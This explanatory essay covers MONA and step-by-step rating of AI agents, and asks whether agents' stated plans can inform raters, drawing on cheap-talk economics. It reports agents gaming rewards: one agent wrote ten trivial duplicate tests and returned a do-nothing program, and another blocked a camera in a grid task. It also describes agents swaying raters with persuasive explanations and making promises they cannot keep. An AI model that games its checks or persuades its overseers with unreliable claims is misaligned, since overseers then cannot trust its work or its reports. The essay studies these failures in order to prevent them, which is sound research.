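# Letting AI agents explain multi-step plans to the people who rate their steps

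## Training an agent on ratings of its single steps

An AI agent is a program, nowadays usually a large language model with access to tools, that works through a task by taking one action after another, such as running a search, editing a file or sending an email. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task, a scoring process rates the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The score can be based on the final result, or a person or second model can score each action by judging whether it looks sensible before anyone sees how it turns out. Some safety researchers favour scoring each action for future agents whose long plans people could no longer follow. However, a judge who sees one action at a time may not know what the agent means to do next, and may give a low score to the first steps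 of a good plan. Letting the agent explain its plan would help with this problem, but it would also give the agent a way to persuade the judge to score it highly.

The reward is the number that scoring produces. The agent's policy is the rule that maps its current situation (the state) to an action. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, and training changes its weights. A step is a stretch of the agent's work that ends when the agent receives a reward, or a response from its surroundings that it could act on. One turn of a conversation or one request to a website is a step. The step rater is the person or model that scores a step before its later consequences are known.

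In ordinary reinforcement learning, the algorithm credits each step with its own reward and also with the rewards that came after it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, write the aim of such training roughly like this:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{a}\Big( r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T\big]\Big)$$

In state $s_i$, the policy $\pi$ should pick the action $a$ that maximizes the expression in brackets. The first term is the reward for the current step. The second is the expected sum of the rewards from $r_{i+1}$ at the next step to $r_T$ at the last, where the discount $\gamma$ can make distant rewards count for less.

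The agent's foresight comes from the second term. A chess program can learn to sacrifice a knight because wins tended to follow that sacrifice over many games, and training can reinforce the move without anyone understanding it. This is a strength in chess, where the reward (winning) is exactly what the designers want. For most tasks outside games, designers can only write down a reward that is close to what they want, and the same mechanism will reinforce whatever early moves lead to high scores later.

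### Reward hacking in one step and in several

Reward hacking occurs when an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot tells a user what they already believe and they rate the answer highly. In multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy earns a high total reward through at least two steps that are both necessary, with neither sufficient alone.

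One of their experiments gives a small example of the multi-step kind. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, solve short programming problems in two steps. In the first step, the agent wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the output that a correct program should return. A frozen model of the same type rated the tests, giving a full point to each one with a legitimate input and the right expected output. The rater ignored coverage, or whether the ten tests together would catch a faulty program. In the second step, the agent wrote the program, and its reward was mainly the fraction of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers measured how well the programs actually worked with a separate set of good tests that they kept out of training.

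After about 500 training updates, the agent under ordinary reinforcement learning had found a way to get reward without solving the problem. When asked for a program to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1 to 5 already in order, and then submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. All ten tests are correct and the program passes them, but it doesn't sort. The trick works only when the agent combines the repeated test with the do-nothing program, because ten copies of a trivial test get little or no extra reward in the first step, and a program that does nothing would fail decent tests in the second. Later in training, the agent settled into repeating one test and returning a constant.

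The comparison agent trained on the same problems, with the same raters and the same rewards for each step. The only difference was that the algorithm split each attempt into two one-step attempts, so the program's score did not affect the reward for the step in which the agent wrote the tests. This agent solved the sorting problem by calling a sorting function. In a comparison with ten random seeds for each method, it received lower rewards in training than the first agent, but its programs did better on the held-out tests. According to Farquhar and colleagues, both agents came across the hacking strategy while exploring, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

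The two agents' tests differed even before the hack was obvious. At around 300 to 400 updates, on a problem about capitalizing the first and last letters of words, the ordinary agent tested only single words and one empty string. The other agent also tested whole sentences, single letters and a string of blanks.

The researchers designed this artificial two-step setting to bring out the hack, and they told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve. They also suspect that the length penalty made do-nothing programs especially attractive. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how often such hacks occur in ordinary development work. It is much better evidence of their cause, because the two agents received identical ratings. Scoring every step did not prevent the hack under ordinary training. The agent learned first steps that satisfied the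 rater and also set up an easy second step.

### The MONA objective

The comparison agent is trained with MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The first half of the method is myopic training, which reinforces each step using only the reward for that step. This is equivalent to setting $\gamma$ to zero in the formula above, which removes the second term.

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, compares the position of an agent under myopic training to writing an email while sincerely believing that the world will end just before you press Send. Your boss will then read the email at the gates of heaven and decide whether sending it would have been right for the project. You press Send, the world carries on, and you begin the next email with the same belief. Even a lazy or disloyal employee cares a little about next week's meeting, but myopic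 training gives the agent no reason to care about next week except to the extent that the boss considers it when judging the email.

That exception is the second half of MONA. Without it the training would give the agent no reason to prepare for anything, so the designers add approval: the step rater's score for how useful a step seems for the rest of the task. The objective becomes

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{a}\left( r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a) \right)$$

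Here $r^I$ is the instantaneous reward for what the step achieves immediately, and $r^A$ is the approval. The agent should choose the action with the largest sum of the two. Later effects count only through $r^A$, and the rater has to estimate them without looking at what the step led to. In the programming experiment, the rating of the tests served as approval, since tests matter there only for the program that follows. The split between $r^I$ and $r^A$ is partly a conceptual convenience, and a real system may well produce one number that covers both.

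An agent trained this way can still make far-sighted moves. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for a step equals the future reward that the best possible policy could expect after it, the resulting agent is optimal for the task as a whole, even though it was trained without later rewards. If the approval equals what some human expert could expect to earn from there on, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Both results assume perfect optimization and a rater who estimates future reward exactly. They show that the agent's performance is limited by the quality of the approval rather than by the short training horizon itself, so the agent will learn only those far-sighted moves whose point the rater can see.

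### What the agent still has an incentive to influence

Theorem 3.1 of the MONA paper makes the safety argument more exact using causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, arrows run from causes to effects, and marks identify the agent's decision and the quantities it maximizes. By a criterion from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, an agent has an incentive to control a variable if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that variable, to one of those quantities.

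Under ordinary reinforcement learning, every later reward is such a quantity. The agent's action affects the immediate state, which affects the next one, and so on through the last reward, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. A MONA agent maximizes only the immediate reward and the present approval. Its action still affects later states and rewards, but they don't affect anything it maximizes at this step. By the theorem, it has an incentive to control the immediate state, the immediate reward and the present approval, but no incentive to control any later state or reward.

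So while the test-writing agent writes the tests, it gains from getting them a good rating but not from making the next step easier. The theorem doesn't restrict how the agent gets that rating. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has an incentive to manipulate the source of the approval, for example by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well when it won't.

They consider this tradeoff worthwhile because a single step is usually easier to judge than a long strategy. It is worthwhile only if designers keep the steps small enough for the rater to judge accurately. Single-step hacks remain possible in the programming experiment too. In the second step, the agent could write a program that recognizes each test input and prints the expected answer, and MONA does nothing to discourage this.

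The theorem also covers only what the training rewards, and a model can behave in ways that its training never rewarded. A hack may still happen by chance if each of its steps looks best to the rater. Byrnes also doubts that the agent would stay indifferent to the future. Forming expectations about the future helps an agent predict what the rater will say, so he expects a capable agent to develop some preferences about later events. If he is right, removing the incentive for multi-step hacks is a real improvement but does not guarantee that the agent will avoid them.

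### From approval-directed agents to MONA

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an earlier version of this idea in 2014, under the name "approval-directed agents." Such an agent would estimate how highly an overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer considered it at length, and then take the action with the highest estimate. Farquhar and colleagues say their conceptual target is similar.

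In 2022 Ought, an organization building an AI research assistant, published *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which argued for systems that divide a task into parts people can understand and that learn from direct supervision of the reasoning steps. Part of the reason was practical, since nobody can wait decades to learn whether a long-range forecast was good. Ought credited Christiano and Jonathan Uesato with most of what was new in the argument. The vocabulary then spread in a narrower sense, and OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* defined process supervision as feedback on each step of a model's written-out reasoning. That definition doesn't specify whether later rewards also flow back to earlier steps, which was the difference between the two agents in the programming experiment.

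In Byrnes's account of a version by Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI risk, the AI thinks in isolation from the outside world and then proposes a step. In a small share of cases, people freeze the process, judge the proposal without carrying it out, and use their verdict to update only the thinking done since the previous step. It took Byrnes many hours and a very long comment thread with Karnofsky to see that this limit on the update was essential. In 2025 he added the name MONA to the title of his post. The MONA paper supplied the formal objective, the theorem and the experiments.

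The researchers behind MONA did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025. Developers could probably still notice and patch reward hacking then, and an agent trained with MONA will almost by definition collect less reward than one trained the ordinary way. The researchers advised more monitoring first, except where even rare disguised failures would be intolerable and the monitor can't catch them all. No laboratory appears to have reported since then that it trains its released models with MONA.

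Follow-up experiments are also limited. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a study by an independent researcher, returned to another of the original test settings, a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and push in two. In the data that the DeepMind team had released, the agent hacked in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training and in none under MONA with perfect approval. Heath then tried approval from a learned model, which is closer to what a developer would have. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, against 99.9% with perfect approval. Heath's runs were hundreds of times shorter than the original ones, so the low figure may only reflect too little training. The absence of hacking is weak evidence for the same reason, since an agent that mostly fails at the task has had little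 chance to learn the hack.

How to produce good approval is thus still largely an open question. Farquhar and colleagues list several possible sources, including a hand-written scoring rule, a model of human preferences, scores from people, and AI raters that follow written principles. They add that, whichever source a developer chooses, the rater could first read the agent's own reasons for an action and only then score it. In their view, this would leave the case for MONA unchanged but could make single-step reward hacking more likely.

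## Why the first steps of a good plan can look bad

Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, describes a man who drives a friend with a ruptured appendix to the hospital. He speeds, weaves through traffic, runs red lights and even drives on a sidewalk, though he is careful not to hit other cars. Afterwards he explains that he thought his friend's life was in danger. A bystander who saw only the car running a red light, and didn't know where it was going, would have called the driver reckless, and would be right about most drivers who run red lights.

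Langley uses the case to argue that artificial agents should be able to justify their actions on request. The driver in his example explains himself after the trip, but a step rater has to give a score while the car is still in the intersection. Under myopic training, a good result later can't make up for a low score.

### The value of a step under a given continuation

The continuation is the sequence of steps taken after the current one. If $\mu$ is the rule that picks those steps, $Q^{\mu}(s_i, a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s_i$ and then following $\mu$. This value is the sum of rewards that ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes. A step has no definite value until $\mu$ is specified, because the later rewards depend on the later actions, and the agent, the rater or somebody else could be choosing those actions.

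Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up a slow web page that shows sales reports. The agent could add a cache, which keeps a finished copy of each report so that the server doesn't have to build it again. Hardly any work remains after that, so say this step is worth 4 no matter who does the rest. Or the agent could split the large database table behind the page into several smaller ones, which breaks the page's queries until someone rewrites them. If the right steps follow, the page becomes fast for every report, which is worth 10, but otherwise the company is left with a broken page to repair, which is worth −3.

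A rater who gives the right steps a chance $p$ of following values the second option at

$$10p - 3(1-p) = 13p - 3$$

At $p = 0.3$ this comes to 0.9, so the rater prefers the cache. Taking the table apart is the better choice only if $13p - 3 > 4$, so $p$ must exceed 7/13, or about 54%. If the agent was in fact certain to finish the job, the low rating leaves the company 6 worse off. But 0.9 is still the correct value given what the rater knew.

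Overconfident raters also make mistakes. A rater who puts a plan's chance of success at 90% when it is really 30% will approve a step worth 0.9 over one worth 4. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) simulated both kinds of error on a small grid with cliffs. An artificial rater compared stretches of an agent's movement, assuming that the agent moved at random some fraction of the time. An agent that never moved at random earned 7.92 on average after training with a rater who assumed no random moves, and 3.47 with a rater who assumed random moves half the time. When half the agent's moves really were random, the rater who assumed none taught it to walk along the cliff edge, and it did worse than with an accurate rater. There were exceptions, such as at 10% random moves, where the rater who assumed none got better results than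 the accurate one.

In chess, researchers can hold the moves fixed and change who follows them up. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, note that people often play a move recommended by a chess engine and then find that they can't follow it up. They set up games between two teams, each with a strong engine and a weak partner, and tossed a coin before every move to decide which teammate would make it. The weak partner was Maia, a program that imitates human players, here those at roughly the 20th percentile of an online chess site. One team's strong engine was Leela, an open-source relative of AlphaZero. The other team's strong engine chose its moves by averaging over who might make the next two.

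That second engine scored 66.5% against Leela in the team games but 14% in ordinary chess. Another engine, built from only Maia and a search procedure, scored under 1% against Leela in ordinary chess but still came out ahead in the team games. Leela's moves were stronger in ordinary chess, where Leela would play the rest of the game itself, but weaker in the team games, where Maia might have to continue.

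Human raters seem to guess what an agent will do next from their impression of it. In a second experiment by Dandekar and colleagues, people compared pairs of clips from a driving simulator. All the driving was legal, but one clip in each pair showed faster driving with less room for error. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. With 46 people per group, those who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched nothing, and the analysis counted only answers given with extreme confidence. The study therefore supports the idea that raters consider what the car might do after the clip ends, but it doesn't show that this usually changes ratings by much.

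Dandekar and colleagues also explain why a rater and an agent can disagree about risk without either being confused. The agent's later choices aren't a risk for the agent, since it will make them itself. The rater can influence only the present step, so even a choice the agent is certain to make is a risk for the rater. This slightly overstates the risk in MONA, where the rater will also score the later steps and can reward the right follow-up. But the rater can count on that only if they expect the agent to propose the follow-up and expect to recognize it themselves.

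### Whose continuation the rater should assume

The MONA paper lists ways to form approval, roughly in order of safety. In the most cautious one, the rater predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves a step to the extent that it would help them do so. Farquhar and colleagues count this among the safest options and also the most restrictive. Suppose the person rating the database work has never reorganized a table and gives themselves a 5% chance of finishing the job. They would rate the step −2.35, even if they were sure the agent could do the rest perfectly. Hearing the agent's plan would change this rating only if it taught the rater how to do the work.

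The theory in the paper's appendix shows a limit of this rule. An agent whose approval equals the value of an expert's continuation picks the best action at every step on the assumption that the expert takes over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as a one-step improvement on the expert, where pure imitation would be a zero-step improvement. Such an agent can outdo the expert at a long series of separate choices, but it will pass over a plan that needs two unusual choices in a row if the first is worth little without the second and the expert wouldn't make the second. In the database example, if one more skilled step would finish the job once the table was apart, the agent would take that step if it found the table already apart, but it would never take the table apart itself.

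Farquhar and colleagues think this rule is probably too conservative, because judging a plan is usually easier than devising and carrying out one. Their alternative is for the rater to predict how useful a step will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent then does. They expect this often to be the right approach, and they regard the ratings in their main experiments as an instance of it. The difficulty is that the rater is now judging a plan they haven't seen. At best, the value they arrive at is an average over the continuations they can imagine:

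$$\sum_{\mu} P(\mu)\, Q^{\mu}(s_i, a)$$

Here $P(\mu)$ is the rater's estimate of how likely the agent is to continue in the way $\mu$ describes. The 30% in the database example is one such estimate, and it combines doubt about what the agent intends with doubt about what it can do. The rater might think that half of all agents that take a table apart intend to rebuild the page around the smaller tables, and that 60% of those would succeed. A plan explanation is text the agent gives with a step, describing what it will do next and why the step helps. It can reduce the rater's doubt about what the agent intends. If the rater had good grounds to believe the explanation, the estimate would rise to 60% and the value of the step to 4.8, which is higher than the value of the cache.

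In the programming experiment, the agent always wrote tests and then a program, so the rater of the tests had little need to guess what would come next. MONA's good performance there is therefore weak evidence about tasks where a step could belong to many different plans.

### Scoring down what the rater doesn't understand

A developer could accept the loss and tell raters to give low scores to anything they can't follow. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes on AI alignment, proposed this to Paul Christiano in an online discussion of informed oversight, Christiano's term for the problem of giving a rater access to everything the agent knows about how good an action is. Dai granted that low scores would limit the agent to the rater's level, but he thought this was acceptable because Christiano's wider scheme makes the rater stronger over time. Dai also suggested that if this didn't work,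 the agent could explain its reasons along with the action, and the rater could use the explanation as a hint.

Christiano answered that some actions reliably turn out well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that using such patterns may be a large part of human intelligence. An agent that loses points for every action the rater can't explain will never take these actions. Strengthening the rater may not help until much later, and by then the agent will have found more sophisticated actions that the rater still can't explain.

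Dai then asked why the rater couldn't notice that such an action works and approve it on its record. Christiano objected that a good record shows only that the results looked good. The agent may know why they weren't, and a rater who relies on the record will reward the action anyway. But he also thought that raters have to judge actions partly by their records, so the risk remains even when nobody waits to see a particular step's results.

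Dai next suggested that the rater could ask how much they would approve of the action if they had thought of it themselves, which is close to the most cautious rule in the MONA paper. Some harmful actions would get through, but that would also happen if the rater made all the decisions. Christiano thought the two cases differ because people who judge someone else's proposal may not understand why it works. People who reach a sophisticated decision themselves usually do, unless they were lucky or ran a very powerful search.

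As for explanations, Christiano named two problems:

- Sometimes the rater needs a hint about why an action is bad. One could extend the proposal into a debate, with another system arguing the other side, but it remains an open question whether debate works.
- An agent can know something because of complicated regularities in its training data, and hints may not be enough to pass that knowledge on to the rater.

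In the database example, the agent might know that the nightly billing program also reads the old table, but an explanation written to justify the step could leave that out. The second problem would arise if the agent favoured the step because the company's system resembled thousands of others in its training data, but couldn't turn that resemblance into a reason the rater could check. Hamade and colleagues similarly observe that some good chess moves may have no short explanation. They propose calling a move interpretable if a weaker player can follow it up well, a test that doesn't require an explanation of the move.

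Dai was left unsure whether informed oversight was a real problem, and neither Dai nor Christiano offered any measurements. Christiano's argument is strong against the hope that explanations could let the rater understand as much as the agent does, but weaker against the more modest use of explanations considered here. The rater of the database step lacks an ordinary fact about what the agent plans to do next, which takes a few sentences to state. They don't need everything the agent has learned from its training data. Still, the billing program shows that even a true account of the plan can leave out the reason to reject it.

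### How much a developer would lose

The size of the loss depends on how often good plans begin with steps that a well-informed rater would reject. The usual example is Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in the second game of its March 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players at first, but they later came to see it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues write that such a move would be "difficult, if not impossible" to get with MONA, because the foresight behind it surprised people.

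Daniel Filan, who follows computer Go closely, questioned whether human experts would have rated AlphaGo's move low when he interviewed David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, on his podcast AXRP. Lee thought about the move for a long time instead of treating it as a mistake, and the commentators found it unusual but seemed to see some of the point. Lindner suspected that a human expert would still have rated it low because it was so unlike human play. Filan agreed that a good amateur, around 5-dan, would have done so, but thought a top player of the time might have rated it highly. Lindner then conceded that a team of experts might also have approved it after a long debate.

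By Filan's account, people who studied Move 37 didn't think it was a blunder, but they also didn't see why it had to be the best move. This matters for training because a rater who finds Move 37 respectable but a familiar move slightly better will teach the agent to play the familiar move.

Filan thought some openings discovered by Go programs were better examples. A human expert sees an obvious strong reply to one of these moves, but the program answers it with something the expert hadn't considered. The first move makes sense only after this has happened two or three more times. Looking about ten moves ahead is often enough, in a game that typically lasts around 200. If other plans are similar, a rater could recover much of the loss by seeing a short stretch of the intended continuation. Filan proposed measuring the loss by training a Go program on the judgments of a 5-dan amateur and seeing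 how far it could surpass the amateur. Go would be a favourable case, though, because everyone can see the whole board and the program has no private knowledge of the position.

Byrnes expects a much greater loss in long projects, because the rater hasn't done the work that led up to the step. He imagines an AI that is designing an airplane and proposes to email a bolt supplier to ask at what temperature its factory tempers steel. This may be an excellent idea, but the rater would need to know a lot about the design and metallurgy to recognize it. Because the agent optimizes only for the rating, the rater must not only confirm that the email is reasonable but also pick it out from perhaps a million similar proposals as the one that moves the project forward. Byrnes thinks the rater would have to redo a large part of the project to do that.

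Steps that gather information are even harder to judge. In another of Byrnes's examples, the AI says it isn't certain how to calculate the legal intensity limit for certain laser pulses, and asks to buy a safety standard for $225. The purchase is useful only if what the AI reads could change what it does next, so its value comes entirely from later steps. Its value also depends on whether the AI is really uncertain, which the rater can't observe. Byrnes concludes that training will produce requests that look to the rater as if they might resolve an AI's uncertainty, which is much worse than producing requests that actually resolve it.

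He thinks the total loss of capability would be very large for advanced systems, perhaps so large that they couldn't accomplish anything significant. But he assumes that future AI will learn in a way that resembles the human brain, and says the argument may not apply to large language models. For the systems of 2023, when he wrote, he thought there might be no loss, or even a gain. He also worried that he had missed good replies. One reply is that agents built on language models record much of their work as text. A second model could read the whole record of the airplane project before scoring the email, which would narrow the gap in context but wouldn't reveal what the agent planned to do with the answer.

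Lindner is more optimistic because he thinks people can recognize good ideas they couldn't have had. He often reads a student's research proposal and sees that someone should carry it out, although he would never have thought of it. He infers that an agent trained on his ratings could become a much better researcher than he is. But a research proposal sets out its later steps and gives reasons for them. Lindner's experience is therefore good evidence that raters can judge plans someone has explained to them, but little evidence of how well he would do if he saw only the student's first action.

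Developers could also recover some of the lost plans without explanations by making training slightly less myopic. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version that credits a step with the rewards of the next few steps and uses approval only for what comes after. If that window covered the rewriting of the page's queries, the measured speed of the page would count towards the decision to take the table apart, and the rater wouldn't have to guess. On their grid with the camera, a longer window made up for inaccurate approval, and with some settings the agent performed well without hacking. But longer windows also made the agent more likely to learn to block the camera. With a plan explanation, the window would stay at a single step, and the rater would learn about the later steps from the agent's own account.

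## What an agent's stated plan can tell the rater

Suppose the agent that wants to split the database table sends this explanation with the step: "Four queries on the reports page read this table. With a separate table for each month, each query will finish in under a second. Next I will rewrite the queries." An agent with a sound plan, one it would carry through to a working page, could write this, but so could an agent that would leave the page broken. A careful rater's conclusion should depend on how much of the text they can check before scoring the step, and on how often an agent without a sound plan would write the same thing.

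### Facts, predictions and intentions

The sentence about the four queries is a claim about the company's current code, so a rater with access to that code can check it by searching for the table's name. The same search would turn up the nightly billing program that the explanation leaves out.

The claim about speed is a prediction about what an action will cause. The rater can't look this up, but they can split a copy of the table and time the queries, or check how similar jobs went. A trial on a copy is good evidence if the copy resembles the real system. For many actions, such as emailing a supplier, the rater can't run a trial and has to judge the reasoning.

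When an agent writes "Next I will rewrite the queries," the rater can't yet know whether it will, but can check whether it is able to. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied promises that a model can't keep, as when a chatbot that runs only when a user writes to it promises a reminder for tomorrow. Models were given 293 requests for some later action. With no tools and no description of their own setup, four small open models gave failing responses 45.9% of the time, either promising something they couldn't do or claiming to have done it already. The figure for GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, was 4.4%, though the same model also served as the judge. A rater of the database step could check whether the agent has permission to change the page's code and will run again after this step.

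### When the agent's words carry no information

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the receiver can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows something and a receiver whose decision affects them both. In the model's equilibria, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the sender reports only a range that contains the true value. According to lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, full honesty is possible if the two sides want the same thing, but talk is useless if one side's gain is always the other's loss.

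An agent rewarded for approval fits neither extreme, because it benefits from a high rating whether or not its plan is good. In *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) studied senders of this type, such as a salesperson on commission. In equilibrium, every message such a sender uses must bring it the same payoff, since otherwise it would switch to a message with a higher payoff.

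This condition is enough to settle the database example. Let $p_m$ be the rater's belief, after reading explanation $m$, that the agent will finish the job. The rating is then $13p_m - 3$. If one explanation earned a higher rating than another, every agent would give it, with or without a sound plan. All the explanations in use must therefore lead to the same rating, and so to the same belief. The rater's beliefs must also average out to the 30% they started with:

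$$\sum_m P(m)\, p_m = 0.3$$

So each $p_m$ is 0.3. The rater scores the step at 0.9 and prefers the cache, just as if the agent had written nothing. The argument needs all of these assumptions:

- The agent cares only about the rating, and cares equally whether its plan is sound or not.
- Any agent can write any explanation at no cost.
- The rater can't check the explanation, and a false one has no later consequences for the agent.
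- The rater knows all this and updates their beliefs correctly.
- The rating depends on a single quantity, here the chance that the agent finishes the job.

Myopic training brings the first assumption closer to the truth. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent that persuades the rater to approve a bad step loses reward later when the page stays broken, so it has some incentive to help the rater judge correctly. MONA removes that incentive along with the one for multi-step reward hacking. But real language models don't follow their incentives perfectly, so a model that habitually described its plans honestly before this training could still give informative explanations while the habit lasts.

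Something close to the useless message does occur in practice. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, a 2026 paper, measured how strongly agents committed to a policy before a test that pressured them to break it. Every model expressed strong commitment in every run, with averages of at least 4.9 on a five-point scale. The models then broke the policy in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. They mostly kept their promises, but an operator couldn't have used those promises to predict which runs would go wrong. The paper notes that more specific questions might have helped predict this, but it didn't test any.

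The last assumption in the list allows for exceptions. *Clearly Biased Experts* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2008) shows that an openly biased expert can still be credible when comparing several things. A seller who wants to make a sale, but doesn't care which product the customer buys, has no reason to lie about which is best. If an agent offered the rater two ways of splitting the table and would get the same approval for either, the rater could likewise believe what it said about which is better, though that wouldn't help the rater decide whether to split the table at all.

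Lipnowski and Ravid also show that some information can get through even when the sender has a favourite. A think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, exactly one of which is good, with equal chances. It gains 2 if the lawmaker passes the second reform, 1 for the first and nothing for neither. The lawmaker will pass a reform only if at least 75% sure that it is good. If the lawmaker always trusted the think tank, it would recommend the second reform every time. But suppose it recommends the second reform whenever that reform is good and in a third of the cases where it isn't. After that recommendation, the lawmaker is exactly 75% sure the second reform is good, and so is indifferent between passing it and passing neither. If the lawmaker then passes it half the time, either recommendation gains the think tank 1 on average, and it has no reason to change what it does.

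*Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) finds that some such arrangements disappear if the sender cares even slightly about the truth of the matter. It also cites an earlier result that, in a class of games Chakraborty and Harbaugh studied, no informative equilibrium survives slight doubt about what the sender wants. Developers rarely know a trained model's preferences that precisely, so they shouldn't rely on these arrangements.

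### How good a check has to be

Now suppose the rater has a check that passes every true explanation and catches a share $d$ of the false ones. An explanation counts as false here if the agent won't finish the job, whether it never meant to or would try and fail. The rater's belief after an explanation passes is

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7(1-d)}$$

A check that catches half of the false explanations raises the rater's belief to 46% and the value of the step to 3, which is still less than the cache. The belief reaches the required 54% only when $d$ is at least about 63%. If the check also wrongly rejects a fifth of the true explanations, it has to catch 71% of the false ones. The required catch rate also depends heavily on the rater's initial belief. It would be only 14% for a rater who began at 50%, and 90% for one who began at 10%.

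Half of the agents have no intention of rebuilding the page. A check that exposes only those agents would have to catch about 89% of them, because agents that intend to rebuild the page but would fail still pass.

$d$ may also not be fixed. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) models a sender whose audience can pay to check its claims. When checking becomes cheaper, the sender gives less informative messages, because bold claims are more likely to be checked. An agent might similarly write "I will take care of the page afterwards", which leaves a rater who checks with less to catch. A developer who measured $d$ on the old explanations would then overestimate it.

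A fluent explanation can impress a rater even when nothing checks it. Suppose a rater moves to 80% after reading any fluent explanation. The blind rating, given without seeing the explanation, is 0.9, and the explained rating, given after reading it, is 7.4. If every agent can produce a fluent explanation, the step is still worth 0.9 on average, so the whole increase is persuasion, meaning a change in rating that doesn't come from true and relevant information.

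In this example, explanations can lower a rater's average more than they can raise it. A rater who ignores explanations always picks the cache and gets 4. A rater who could perfectly tell sound plans from unsound ones would get 10 in 30% of cases and 4 in the rest, an average of 5.8, so explanations can add at most 1.8 per job. The credulous rater always approves the split and averages 0.9, which is 3.1 less than the cache gives.

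### Evidence the agent can't fake

The results change if the sender can hide facts but can't misstate them. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) models a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. The buyer can verify whatever he reports and can tell when he is holding something back. The buyer assumes the worst about anything missing, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. If quality runs from 1 to 10, for example, the seller of a 10 proves it. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most a 9, so the seller of a 9 proves it too, and so on down the scale. Milgrom credits essentially the same argument to the economist Sanford Grossman.

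Slides from Duke University (2025) list two conditions for this result: disclosure costs nothing, and the sender always has the information and the receiver knows this. Agents often don't meet the second condition. If the database explanation doesn't mention other programs that read the table, the agent may have found the billing program and left it out, or it may never have looked. A log of the agent's searches would help the rater tell which happened, and the rater could refuse to approve the split until the log showed that the agent had looked.

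A rater's limited time weakens the result as well. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few facts. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, so the buyer should assume that every other fact is no better than the worst one shown.

Raters can make fewer errors by deciding in advance what evidence will convince them. *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) gives an example with five facts, each equally likely to favour the speaker or not. The listener wants to agree only if at least three are favourable, but the speaker has time to prove only two. A listener who accepts any two favourable facts makes the wrong decision in 10 of the 32 possible cases. If the facts are numbered and the listener accepts only two with consecutive numbers, such as the second and third, the errors fall to 5 in 32, because most speakers with only two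 favourable facts don't have a consecutive pair. For the database step, this suggests that developers should name the required evidence beforehand, such as a successful run of the billing program on a copy of the split tables, instead of letting the agent choose its best facts.

A speaker's unverifiable claims can also be useful if they guide what the listener checks. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) describes an employer who wants to hire a worker only if their average performance in two earlier jobs was good, but who has time to call only one former employer. If each performance score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, an employer who ignores the worker's account and always calls about the first job errs a quarter of the time. If the worker chooses the job and is hired only with a score of at least two thirds in it, the error falls to a sixth,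 and no other rule does better. In some cases the listener should choose the check at random. For example, if the listener should accept only when at least two of three facts are good, the speaker can name two and the listener can toss a coin to decide which one to check. The error is then 3/16, compared with 1/4 under the best rule without randomness.

A real plan explanation mixes hard evidence with cheap talk. Its claims about the present can come close to Milgrom's verifiable data if the rater reads the code or test output instead of relying on the agent's summary. Predictions fall in between, depending on whether a trial is possible. Statements of intention are closest to cheap talk, and the value of the step in the database example depends mostly on them.

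### A stated intention as a forecast

A person who promises to finish a job usually has a reason to keep the promise, such as their reputation or next month's pay. Myopic training gives an agent no such reason. At the next step, an earlier promise matters only if the rater cares about it or developers have made the plan binding.

"Next I will rewrite the queries" is therefore best read as a forecast that the agent's policy will choose to rewrite the queries once the table is split. The agent can be wrong about this without lying. The forecast also depends on what the next step's rater will approve, and the agent gets no reward now for forecasting accurately.

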